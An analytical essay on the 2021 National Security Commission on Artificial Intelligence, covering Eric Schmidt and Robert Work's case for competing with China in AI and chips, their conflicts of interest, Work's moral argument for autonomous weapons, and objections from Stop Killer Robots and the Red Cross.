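# Eric Schmidt and Robert Work on competing with China in AI and rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons

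## The commission and its call for a national effort to compete with China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as an independent body to advise Congress and the president on AI and national security. Its 15 members came from technology companies, universities and government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice-chair. In 2021 the commission called for a costly national effort to stay ahead of China in AI. It also advised the United States against seeking a global ban on autonomous weapons.

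An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law, the rules of armed conflict, governs its use as it does that of any weapon. It includes distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The United States also has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike.

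Work spent 27 years on active duty in the Marine Corps and was Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017, according to NDIA's *Robert Work*, a biography from a defence industry association. Schmidt had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, until 2020. The commission was bipartisan by design. NSCAI's list of members names Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman, as Schmidt's nominator and Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, as Work's.

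### The events of 2021

In January 2021 the commission released a draft of its final report and discussed it at a public meeting. At the meeting, Work spoke of a "moral imperative" to pursue the hypothesis that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. On 23 February Schmidt appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his written statement, *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) stressed that he was testifying in a personal capacity, but he previewed and endorsed many of the commission's conclusions.

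NSCAI published *The Final Report* on 1 March. Its 16 chapters fall into two parts, one on defending the country and one on winning what the commissioners called the technology competition. Schmidt put its length at 751 pages, including appendices and draft legislation. On 12 March, Schmidt and Work presented it to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, together with commissioners Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator, and Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist.

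They continued the campaign through the spring, though policymakers in Washington were already largely receptive. *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021), written for the Atlantic Council, reports that on 29 April Work and another commissioner, Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, described an "existential" struggle that the United States had joined late. At a Brookings event with Schmidt on 17 May, the host spoke of "the defining contest of the 21st century" (Brookings, 2021).

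### The case for a national effort

Schmidt told the senators that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or ten", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022). He expected even that lead to be hard to keep, because developers publish much of their AI work openly and China would get it immediately. His written statement argued that a country that builds the leading platform early may be very difficult to dislodge in a business such as telecommunications, where a network gains value as more people join it. He called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies a "national crisis".

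Work made the military part of the case, telling the House members that the armed forces would lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster across all their missions (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The reasoning is that a person cannot track and answer a swarm of drones, a missile raid or an automated cyberattack that unfolds in seconds, so a force without AI would lose to a force with it. Schmidt pointed to the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before they strike) to defeat air defences and armoured forces.

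The commission's slogan was "AI-ready by 2025". Work meant that the armed forces should by then have the foundations for using AI throughout their operations: shared data and computing, trained people, and a way of buying software that differed from the way they bought ships. Schmidt offered some mundane examples of the need. He had been aboard a minesweeper where a young sailor watched a screen for mines and, according to the sailor's commanding officer, found them two-thirds of the time. At the Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, he had seen uniformed staff read an order number off one screen and type it into another. Neither problem had much to do with China, and both would be worth fixing even if China had no AI. A good part of the programme rests on this sort of evidence, which strengthens the case for it.

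The commission saw a shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle. Clyburn reported that many of the military and civilian experts the commissioners met at the start had since left government because they could not keep working on AI there. The commission proposed a Digital Service Academy that would be free to students and require graduates to work for the government for five years. Representative Elise Stefanik pointed out that the academy would need up to seven years to graduate its first class, while the deadline was four years away. Clyburn and Work responded with quicker measures, such as a part-time digital reserve and a search for coders already in the military.

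The commission also wanted more skilled immigrants, including a visa for anyone who earned a doctorate in a critical field and passed screening. Schmidt addressed the tension between this proposal and the commission's warnings about Chinese theft of research. He told the senators that Chinese researchers were the largest group among the foreign researchers who wrote the key AI papers, and that driving them out would damage American AI. Klein wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the final report showed the same restraint, since the commissioners wanted to compete with China without ending joint research or cutting all trade in technology.

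They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the Vice President, to run the effort. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked Congress to double non-defence funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. The $8 billion a year that Work wanted for defence research brings the total to $40 billion a year. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called this a "modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending. When Senator Angus King asked whether this amounted to industrial policy, Schmidt conceded that it did, and asked, "can we not call it that?"

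### Chips

The most concrete danger Schmidt and Work described was dependence on Taiwan for chips. They wrote that a single plant there, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A blockade or an invasion could therefore cut off the hardware on which all advanced AI runs. They put the cost of reviving American chipmaking at perhaps $35 billion. The commission set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China, where a generation is one step in the shrinking of circuits.

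By the commissioners' own account, the United States no longer made the most advanced chips. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) noted that Intel, the one American company still trying to make them, was struggling to keep pace with Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. America's partners held the manufacturing lead over China. To keep that lead at two generations, the United States would have to build plants at home and also hold China back. In a written answer after the House hearing, Work favoured holding China back through export controls on a few chokepoints, above all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which the United States and its allies control.

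A lead in chips also does not ensure that better chips get into weapons. At the Senate hearing Herbert Carlisle, a retired Air Force general who headed the defence industry association, said that some US military systems were two generations behind the state of the art, while China could put current components into its equipment very quickly. If he was right, the Pentagon's slow purchasing had already set those systems back by about as much as the lead the commission hoped to gain over China.

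### A contest of values

Work saw the competition with China as one of values as well as money and arms. When Representative Andy Kim asked him how to explain the threat to ordinary voters, he replied that "a technological competition is a values competition at its core". He argued that governments use technology in keeping with the way they rule, and pointed to China's surveillance of its population and suppression of minorities. He also argued that a country's values spread with the equipment it exports. His example was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, whose 5G networks he said had let a foreign government watch its own people.

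The argument explains well enough why a democracy would not want to rely on Chinese systems, but it is weaker as a reason for leading in everything. The government that buys a network decides whether to spy with it, and an American lead in research does not by itself stop one that wants to spy from finding a supplier. Schmidt conceded, Axios reported, that the United States may not need to lead in mass surveillance. He and Work also admitted in their letter that technology had fuelled extremism at home, and that nobody should assume future technology would favour democracy. For that reason the commission tied its programme to privacy safeguards, audits of government AI and redress for people harmed by it. In his answer to Kim, Work gave an economic reason as well as values, citing consultants' estimates that the winner in AI would gain $13 trillion to $15 trillion.

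### What "ahead" measured

The judgement of "one or two years" combined several quite different comparisons, which Work separated at a Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021. He had remarked that China was a little ahead in using AI applications at scale, and a reporter took him to mean that China was far ahead in AI. Work corrected this by going through the six layers into which the commission divided the technology, as transcribed in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

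| Layer | Ahead in 2021, in Work's judgement | His remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | Attracts the best people worldwide, but could lose them through poor immigration policy |
| Hardware | United States | An advantage of the West more broadly |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up in five to ten years |
| Data | China | Has a great deal, with fewer privacy restrictions |
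| Applications | China | "Very good at that" |
| Integration | China | Has a coherent strategy to combine the layers |

The United States and China each led in three layers. Work placed the United States ahead overall because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms the most important. That weighting is reasonable if the goal is the next breakthrough. Applications and integration might matter more to a general who wants working systems in the field, and by that measure China was ahead.

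Schmidt's comparisons also varied by industry. He told the senators that China was "generations ahead" in face recognition and extremely far ahead in mobile payments and electronic commerce. At the House hearing he said that China was perhaps ten times ahead in 5G, in speed and in the number of towers, but that the United States had a small lead in AI generally because of better algorithms. Some of China's leads were in things that Schmidt said the United States would never do.

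At the April briefing, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was asked whether he agreed that China was about two years behind the United States in AI. He declined to give a figure, saying that advantage in such a field was very difficult to measure, and instead contrasted Chinese organisation with American innovation.

The evidence that China would overtake the United States was even weaker. Work relied on Beijing's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He inferred that China did not yet lead and expected to need eight to ten years. But an announced aim is poor evidence of what will happen. Representative Rick Larsen made this point by asking, half-jokingly, why the United States should not declare that it would lead by 2029. He thought China would probably claim to be leading whether or not it was. Work also referred the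 members to a classified annex and said that parts of the intelligence record had surprised him very much. This material may be strong evidence, but the public cannot assess it.

The commissioners did show that China was a serious rival, ahead in several uses of AI and well organised to catch up in others. But they did not establish how large the United States' lead was or when it would end, and much of the 2025 deadline's force came from the impression that both were known.

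### What Congress adopted, and how the gap moved

Congress had begun to act before the final report appeared. The defence act for fiscal year 2021 contained 13 provisions based on the commission's earlier advice, most of them about the workforce. It also set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give university researchers and students subsidised computing power and data, and made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Groen said in April 2021 that the Pentagon was already acting on about half of the roughly 100 recommendations that concerned the military. He could not think of any that it disagreed with, though it had no plan yet for some.

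The largest success was in chips. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor plants in the United States, slightly more than the amount proposed in the letter. It also added a 25 per cent tax credit, compared with the 40 per cent Schmidt had proposed. Research money came more slowly. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still urging Congress to work towards the commission's figure of $32 billion a year.

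China, meanwhile, narrowed the American lead in AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 compared the two countries' best models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that the gap had shrunk from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. That result makes the countries look closer than they were, because the best models were by then all scoring near the top of the test. On MMMU, a test that combines text and images, the American lead was still about 8 points. Schmidt had been right that a lead in AI is hard to hold. This does not mean the commission's programme failed, since nobody can say how the gap would have changed without the chip subsidies and export controls.

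### Who stood to gain

Several commissioners worked for companies that could profit from their advice. Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy came from Amazon Web Services and Andrew Moore worked at Google, all of which sell cloud computing. The commission wanted the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI wherever it could and the national research resource to run on a federation of cloud platforms.

At the House hearing, Representative Virginia Foxx challenged Schmidt over a plan to share military radio spectrum for 5G. She said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reportedly gain from the plan, and called it close to nationalisation. Schmidt replied that he no longer worked at Alphabet but owned a large amount of its stock, that Alphabet was not "at the moment" benefiting from any of these 5G activities, and that she had misunderstood how sharing worked. He also said that the commission's report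 did not specifically suggest what she described. That was a fair correction, but Schmidt had recommended a version of spectrum sharing to the Senate in his own name less than three weeks earlier.

Schmidt also had interests outside Alphabet. He told the senators that he had funded, and still worked with, many startups that wanted to serve the Defense Department, and he cited this as proof that the technology industry was willing to help. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. By February 2022, Work was also a director of an AI company, SparkCognition Government Systems, according to its *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022).

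Congress could hardly have found people who understood commercial AI and had no stake in it, and some of the commissioners' advice went against their own business interests. Louie, a venture capitalist, wanted startups to disclose any money they took from Chinese or Russian investors. The research resource was meant to reduce the dominance of the few companies that could afford the largest computers. Still, the commissioners were judging both how grave the threat was and how much the government should spend on it, and on both questions the answer most alarming to Congress was also the most profitable for their industry. Their estimates of the Chinese threat therefore deserve more outside checking, which the classified annex makes harder.

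### Schmidt after the commission

Schmidt has since become an arms maker. In July 2025 Ukraine announced an agreement with Swift Beat, a drone company he leads, for hundreds of thousands of drones, including interceptors that shoot down Russian attack drones. As far as is publicly known, he had no such company in 2021, but he now has a financial interest in what he says about military autonomy.

Schmidt's views on China have shifted in emphasis. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a crash programme by the US government to build superintelligent AI, because China might respond with sabotage. It still called for the United States to compete, for instance by making more of its own chips and drones. That August, in a *New York Times* essay with the researcher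 Selina Xu, Schmidt complained that Silicon Valley was focused on machines that surpass people while China was putting ordinary AI to use. Applications were one of the layers in which Work had judged China ahead four years earlier.

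## Work's moral argument and the commission's case against a ban

Work made his "moral imperative" remark on 26 January 2021, at the end of a two-day public meeting on the draft final report, not in his March testimony to Congress. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so to reduce casualties from misidentification. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said.

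Work called the claim a hypothesis and asserted only a duty to investigate it, which is much weaker than a duty to field the weapons. In March he stated the underlying claim more firmly, telling the House Armed Services Committee that AI-enabled systems "can make targeting more discriminant and precise" and so reduce civilian casualties. But AI-enabled systems include tools that leave every decision to fire with a person.

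### The argument in steps

The parts of the argument appear in chapter 4 of the final report, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, and in a paper that Work published in April 2021. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Misidentification, which means striking a person or object in the mistaken belief that it is a lawful target, is a leading cause of mistaken strikes.
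2. AI may recognise targets more accurately than people do in combat.
3. If it does, weapons that use it would kill fewer civilians and friendly soldiers.
4. A government with a real chance of sparing those lives ought to find out whether it can.

The fourth step is hard to reject. The second is the hypothesis itself, which Work supported mainly with an example in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He recalled how the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributed the disaster to mental overload among the ship's commanders, who were facing enemy aircraft and gunboats at the same time. He thought better automated handling of the data might have prevented it.

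### The study behind the first step

The evidence for the first step comes from Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which published his *Redefining Human Control* in 2018. Lewis had spent a decade leading many of the Defense Department's studies of lessons from recent operations, according to his Just Security author profile. He wrote that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that collateral damage from strikes on valid targets caused about as many.

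Lewis drew on specific incidents. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province, who had been attacked every day for a week, saw four figures apparently digging on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The figures were girls cutting grass with metal sickles; one died and four were wounded. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that there were children in a convoy, but the troops who decided to attack never learned of it. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

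The cases are convincing evidence that people make terrible mistakes. The figure of "about half" is harder to judge because Lewis did not give the number of incidents, the years they covered or how he classified them. He also wrote of half the *casualties*, which the commission changed to half the *incidents* in its endnote. One strike can kill dozens of people, so the two shares could differ widely. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warns more generally that the Pentagon had released only selections from its studies of civilian casualties, so outsiders could not assess the support for the studies' conclusions.

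Lewis's study also did not compare people with AI. One of his six cases was partly caused by a machine's error. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into their operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

Lewis drew a different lesson from his evidence than Work did. He agreed that having a human pull the trigger does not protect civilians well enough, but the improvement he could document came from better procedures. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned its operations more carefully around civilians and studied normal life in an area before attacking. It caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions.

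He also cited a finding that complicates the third step. Drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, although they carried excellent cameras and precise weapons. Lewis attributed this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and forces that trusted the technology and grew careless about procedure. The finding applied to one war and one period, but in that case better sensors did not produce fewer mistakes.

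Lewis discussed a more exact version of Work's moral argument for autonomy. He proposed that states compare the rate of mistaken strikes by autonomous weapons with the rate for other weapons. If autonomous weapons had the lower rate, humanitarian law might oblige states to use them, since it requires all feasible precautions to spare civilians. This is the right test of Work's hypothesis, but the decisive data would have to come from combat. Lewis suggested starting where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart from combatants, as in undersea warfare and air defence. That would be prudent, but a good record against submarines would be poor evidence of how a weapon would perform in a city.

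### A hypothetical calculation

Even if AI recognises targets better, the number of civilians harmed also depends on how often a force attacks. Suppose a force causes 100 incidents of civilian harm in a year, 50 of them through misidentification. If AI halves the misidentifications and the other 50 incidents remain, the total falls to 75. If the force then carries out a third more strikes with the same weapons, the total returns to 100.

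More generally, if *m* is the share of incidents that are misidentifications and *r* is the fraction of those that AI prevents, the gain disappears once strikes have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *mr*). With both at one half, that factor is 4/3. With *m* still at one half, even a perfect recogniser, with *r* equal to 1, would offset at most a doubling of strikes, because civilians also die in other ways. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists several in American counterterrorism strikes, including secondary explosions and civilians walking into the target area after the weapon's release.

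Work told the House members that AI would improve the "tempo, speed, and scale of operations", which is a reason to expect more strikes. He also said that weapons that coordinate with one another after launch could do the same job in smaller salvos, so there might be fewer strikes. The moral argument depends on which effect would be larger, and Work did not estimate this.

### Autonomy or better recognition

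The first three steps could all be true without supporting autonomous weapons. Software that can distinguish a sickle from a rifle can pass that information to a soldier, who then decides whether to fire. Work's own example fits this arrangement, since he wanted help for overloaded commanders aboard the *Vincennes*. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) continued this line of work by reviewing thousands of incidents to define the problems AI should solve.

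Work also wrote that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their aim point, whereas guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. That is an enormous gain for civilians, but it came mostly from weapons aimed at targets a person had chosen, so it is weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

Better recognition supports autonomy only if waiting for a person would lose the benefit in some situations. This is plausible for missile defence, where there may be only seconds to react. Work also gave the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target, and approving every hit would take 40 operators with a few seconds each. He could have added that people often supervise machines badly, since Lewis warned that operators may accept a computer's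 recommendation without question.

These arguments support autonomy in weapons used against missiles and armoured columns. They are much weaker for a weapon that hunts individual fighters among civilians, where there is often time to look again and where many of the misidentifications in Afghanistan happened. The moral argument is therefore strong against a treaty that would stop research on target recognition, but weak against one that would require a person to approve attacks on people.

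### The commission's four judgments

Chapter 4 presents the commission's position as four judgments. The first is that autonomous weapons "have been and can continue to be" used in keeping with humanitarian law if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. The commissioners thought that better recognition would help distinguish military targets from civilians. They left to a human commander the moral weighing that proportionality requires, and held that a person must answer for whatever the weapon does.

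Work traced the past use of autonomous weapons back to 1943, when the US Navy first used a torpedo that detected German submarines by sound and steered itself towards them. In 1979 the Navy fielded a deep-water mine that could detect a submarine and release a torpedo without further orders. But there were no civilian objects where the mine was laid, and it ignored surface ships. These precedents establish that some autonomous weapons can be lawful in some places, and the first judgment, read strictly, goes no further than that.

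In the second judgment, the commission was confident that existing Pentagon procedures would produce safe and reliable weapons and ensure their lawful use. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and lawyers review every new weapon. Work's example of restraint was LOCAAS, a flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would strike the wrong targets.

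There are two reasons to doubt the second judgment, that existing procedures were enough. The commission devoted part of another chapter to how the Pentagon should adapt its testing for AI, which suggests that those procedures needed changes. And Lewis, whose research the commission relied on, said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the military's safeguards for ordinary airstrikes had systemic flaws and that the same patterns appeared "again and again".

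The third judgment was that there is "little evidence" that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like Directive 3000.09. The commissioners added that Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised an armed drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The Syrian case is some evidence of recklessness, but the advertisement mainly shows what the company hopes to sell. Secrecy about procedures does not establish that there are none, as the commission partly acknowledged when it wrote that they were secret "if they exist at all".

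The fourth judgment was that the United States should not support a global ban.

### Three reasons against a treaty

The commission's first reason for opposing a ban was that states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, even after years of UN talks. The commissioners doubted that anyone could draw a clear line that still spared existing American weapons. Such a line is hard to draw. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles to attack, even though each munition selects its own target within that group. Its directive excludes mines. But the Pentagon had written a definition for its own use in 2012, so states' desire to keep certain weapons was at least part of the obstacle.

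The commission's second reason was the difficulty of verifying a ban. An armed drone may look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, because the difference can lie entirely in the software. The commission argued that inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, which states would refuse because it would expose their weapons to enemies. This is the strongest of the three reasons because it would apply even among governments that negotiated in good faith.

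The third concerned American interests. The commission expected commitments from Russia or China to be empty, so that a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. It also feared a split among allies, which would make it harder for their forces to fight together. According to one of its endnotes, no country that had a mutual defence agreement with the United States had expressed support for a ban. That seems to overlook Brazil, which joined the United States in the Rio Treaty of 1947. Dastin and Dave named Brazil among the 30 countries that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted as wanting a ban.

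None of these reasons depends on Work's hypothesis, because whether the weapons make more or fewer mistakes than people does not determine whether a treaty could be verified or enforced.

The rejection was also conditional. The commission wrote that a ban was "not currently" in the interest of the United States or of international security, and that compliance was impossible to verify "at present". It was open to other agreements on strategic risks, and to limits on specific types of weapon once states could verify them. Its position was more open than headlines about the rejection suggested, though it set no date or test for reconsidering a ban.

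### The five recommendations

The commission did not think that the weapons were safe if left alone. It warned that they might malfunction, or interact in ways nobody had tested, and so escalate a conflict that no government wanted. At the January meeting a commissioner from Microsoft had warned of pressure to build machines that react quickly. Chapter 4 therefore ends with five recommendations to the US government:

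1. State publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
2. Discuss the effect of AI on stability in a crisis with Russia, in an existing dialogue, and set up a similar dialogue with China.
3. Develop standards with allies for building, testing and using autonomous weapons.
4. Pursue technical means of verifying future arms-control agreements.
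5. Fund research on ways to stop the weapons from spreading, such as features that prevent unauthorised people from using them.

The commission proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships at sea. For verification, it suggested that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their operation, which inspectors would spot-check if they suspected a violation. It also considered sharing protective technology with rivals, as the United States did in the 1970s when it gave the Soviet Union the means to prevent unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons.

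The commission's nuclear recommendation weakens its argument that a ban could not be verified. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but thought the promise could still be stabilising, because a country that believes its rivals are not automating their launches has less reason to automate its own. The same reasoning could apply to some limits on other autonomous weapons. The commission could reply that countries would be more tempted to cheat on those limits, because autonomous drones give an army an everyday advantage, while an automated nuclear launch system mostly adds a risk of destroying itself by accident. That distinction is fair, but it means the lack of verification is a stronger objection to some limits than to others, whereas the commission treated it as close to decisive.

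### Who makes the decision

At the March hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked how people would keep judgment and control over defence decisions rather than leave them to algorithms. Work cited Directive 3000.09 and its standard of appropriate human judgment. He concluded that a person would always make "decisions over human life".

Chapter 4 permits more autonomy than most listeners would infer from this, since they would assume that a person decides on each killing. NSCAI wrote that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps autonomously while the person remains accountable. The commission wanted more frequent human authorisation in a changing place such as a city than under water or in space. But it called requiring human approval for every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and argued that such a rule could push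 commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons.

Work's answer is consistent with the chapter only if "decisions over human life" means decisions to begin an attack. That reading would have allowed a commander to send LOCAAS to search its 62 square miles and leave the munition to select which vehicle to destroy, with whoever was in it. Less than seven weeks after the hearing, Work wrote that with an autonomous weapon, "the human activates the weapon, and the weapon selects and engages ...". He also corrected readers who thought that the directive required a person to approve or supervise every attack, but Congress had heard his answer to Khanna rather than this explanation.

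### Work's seven principles

That correction appeared in the April paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank that Work had once led. He thought that the existing policy did not explain closely enough how a person's decision to use a weapon connects with what the weapon then does, and proposed seven principles to fill the gap:

1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee any use of the weapons.
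2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could end in killing, which includes activating an autonomous weapon.
3. People can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about it, its target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. After a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within set limits of law, area and time.
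6. The standard of appropriate human judgment is met as long as the weapon's choice of target is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and someone must investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

The fifth and sixth principles give commanders most of their freedom, and the fourth is the main check on it. A commander who sends a weapon against a known column of tanks in open desert can probably satisfy the fourth. Doing so becomes harder as the search area and time grow, because civilians the commander did not know about may arrive. Work required limits on area and time but proposed no figures, so each commander and the Pentagon's reviewers must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

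## The objections from Stop Killer Robots and arms-control critics

Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. According to its *About Us* page, it has more than 300 members, including Amnesty International and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021.

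### The treaty the campaign wanted

At the start of 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was proposing a treaty that would have left many autonomous weapons legal, although press reports that year described its goal as a ban on killer robots. The campaign had outlined the treaty in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The treaty would cover every weapon whose sensors, rather than a person, determine the object it attacks. It would prohibit weapons that by their nature escape "meaningful human control", such as systems too complex for their users to understand, and set rules to keep the rest under human control. *Key Elements* says the treaty "could" also prohibit weapons that target people.

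By November 2021 Stop Killer Robots was asking outright for a ban on weapons that target people. Its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), put them first on its list of weapons to prohibit. The campaign still holds this position in *Our policies*, and would ban such weapons even when a person controls them.

The 2019 paper divided human control into three parts. The operator should understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate. The weapon should behave predictably and allow a person to intervene after activation. There should be limits on where and how long it operates and what it targets. Much of this resembles Work's seven principles, which also required knowledge of the weapon and limits on area and time, but Work made supervision during the attack optional. The campaign chose the word "control" because it is stronger than "judgment", the word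 in Directive 3000.09.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war, took a similar position on 12 May 2021, ten weeks after the commission's final report. It asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and limit all others.

| | Weapons whose users cannot adequately understand or control them | Weapons that target people | Other autonomous weapons |
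|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 2019 | Prohibit | Possibly prohibit | Require human control |
| Campaign, from November 2021 | Prohibit | Prohibit | Require human control |
| Red Cross, from May 2021 | Prohibit | Prohibit | Limit targets, area, duration and setting; require supervision |

The Red Cross limits might, for instance, restrict a weapon to targets that are military by nature, such as warships, and to places without civilians. Armed forces already do something close to this. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and that an operator can almost always intervene. States would therefore keep most of their current capabilities but give up a good deal of what they might build later.

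The commission had rejected a much broader treaty, one prohibiting "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems" as a class. It worried that a definition would cover existing American weapons, but this is less of a problem for a proposal to prohibit some weapons and regulate others. The campaign's treaty would cover the CBU-105, which seeks out vehicles, but the weapon could stay in use if commanders kept enough control over it. The commission's worry about verification still applies, since new software might turn a permitted anti-tank drone into one that hunts people. The campaign's 2019 paper called for verification measures but did not describe any.

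The difference between a ban and a partly prohibitive treaty also matters when counting supporters. In January 2021 the campaign listed 30 countries that wanted a ban. By November 2026 it counted 130 in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), but a country can support binding rules without supporting a ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that talks that month ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

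### Arms races

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, responded to the draft report in January 2021, telling Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races". This is the old argument that each side arms because it fears the other and sees the other's precautions as a threat.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence had already explained to the commission, in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), why AI could make this worse. A rival's AI is harder to assess than its conventional forces, so a cautious government may assume the worst. The groups also feared that political and military incentives would reward quick deployment over safety.

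The commission replied that America's rivals were building these weapons anyway. The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* quotes its warning that defending against an adversary that has AI without using AI is "an invitation to disaster". In Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?*, Sara Van Goozen, a political philosopher at the University of York, conceded that it might be better for the United States to have the weapons too if China and Russia develop them, but added that "this is the very logic of arms races".

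The commission and its critics can both be right, because arming may be each country's best response to the other and still leave both less safe. The commission's reply is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement that each country could trust the other to keep. The commission also recognised that competition could push states into fielding untested systems. It raised this danger when discussing America's competitors, but the Pentagon would face the same pressure.

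Other critics exaggerated. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* predicted that scholars with "even the slightest connection to China" would lose their places in American universities. The commission had proposed stricter visa checks but opposed cutting scientific ties, and Schmidt had told senators that driving out Chinese researchers would damage American AI. The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021) reported that the robot arms control committee had described the commission as "all US tech companies" seeking defence money. Several commissioners did have such interests, but others came from universities and government.

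### Proliferation and lawbreaking

Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill. He predicted "grave violations of international law".

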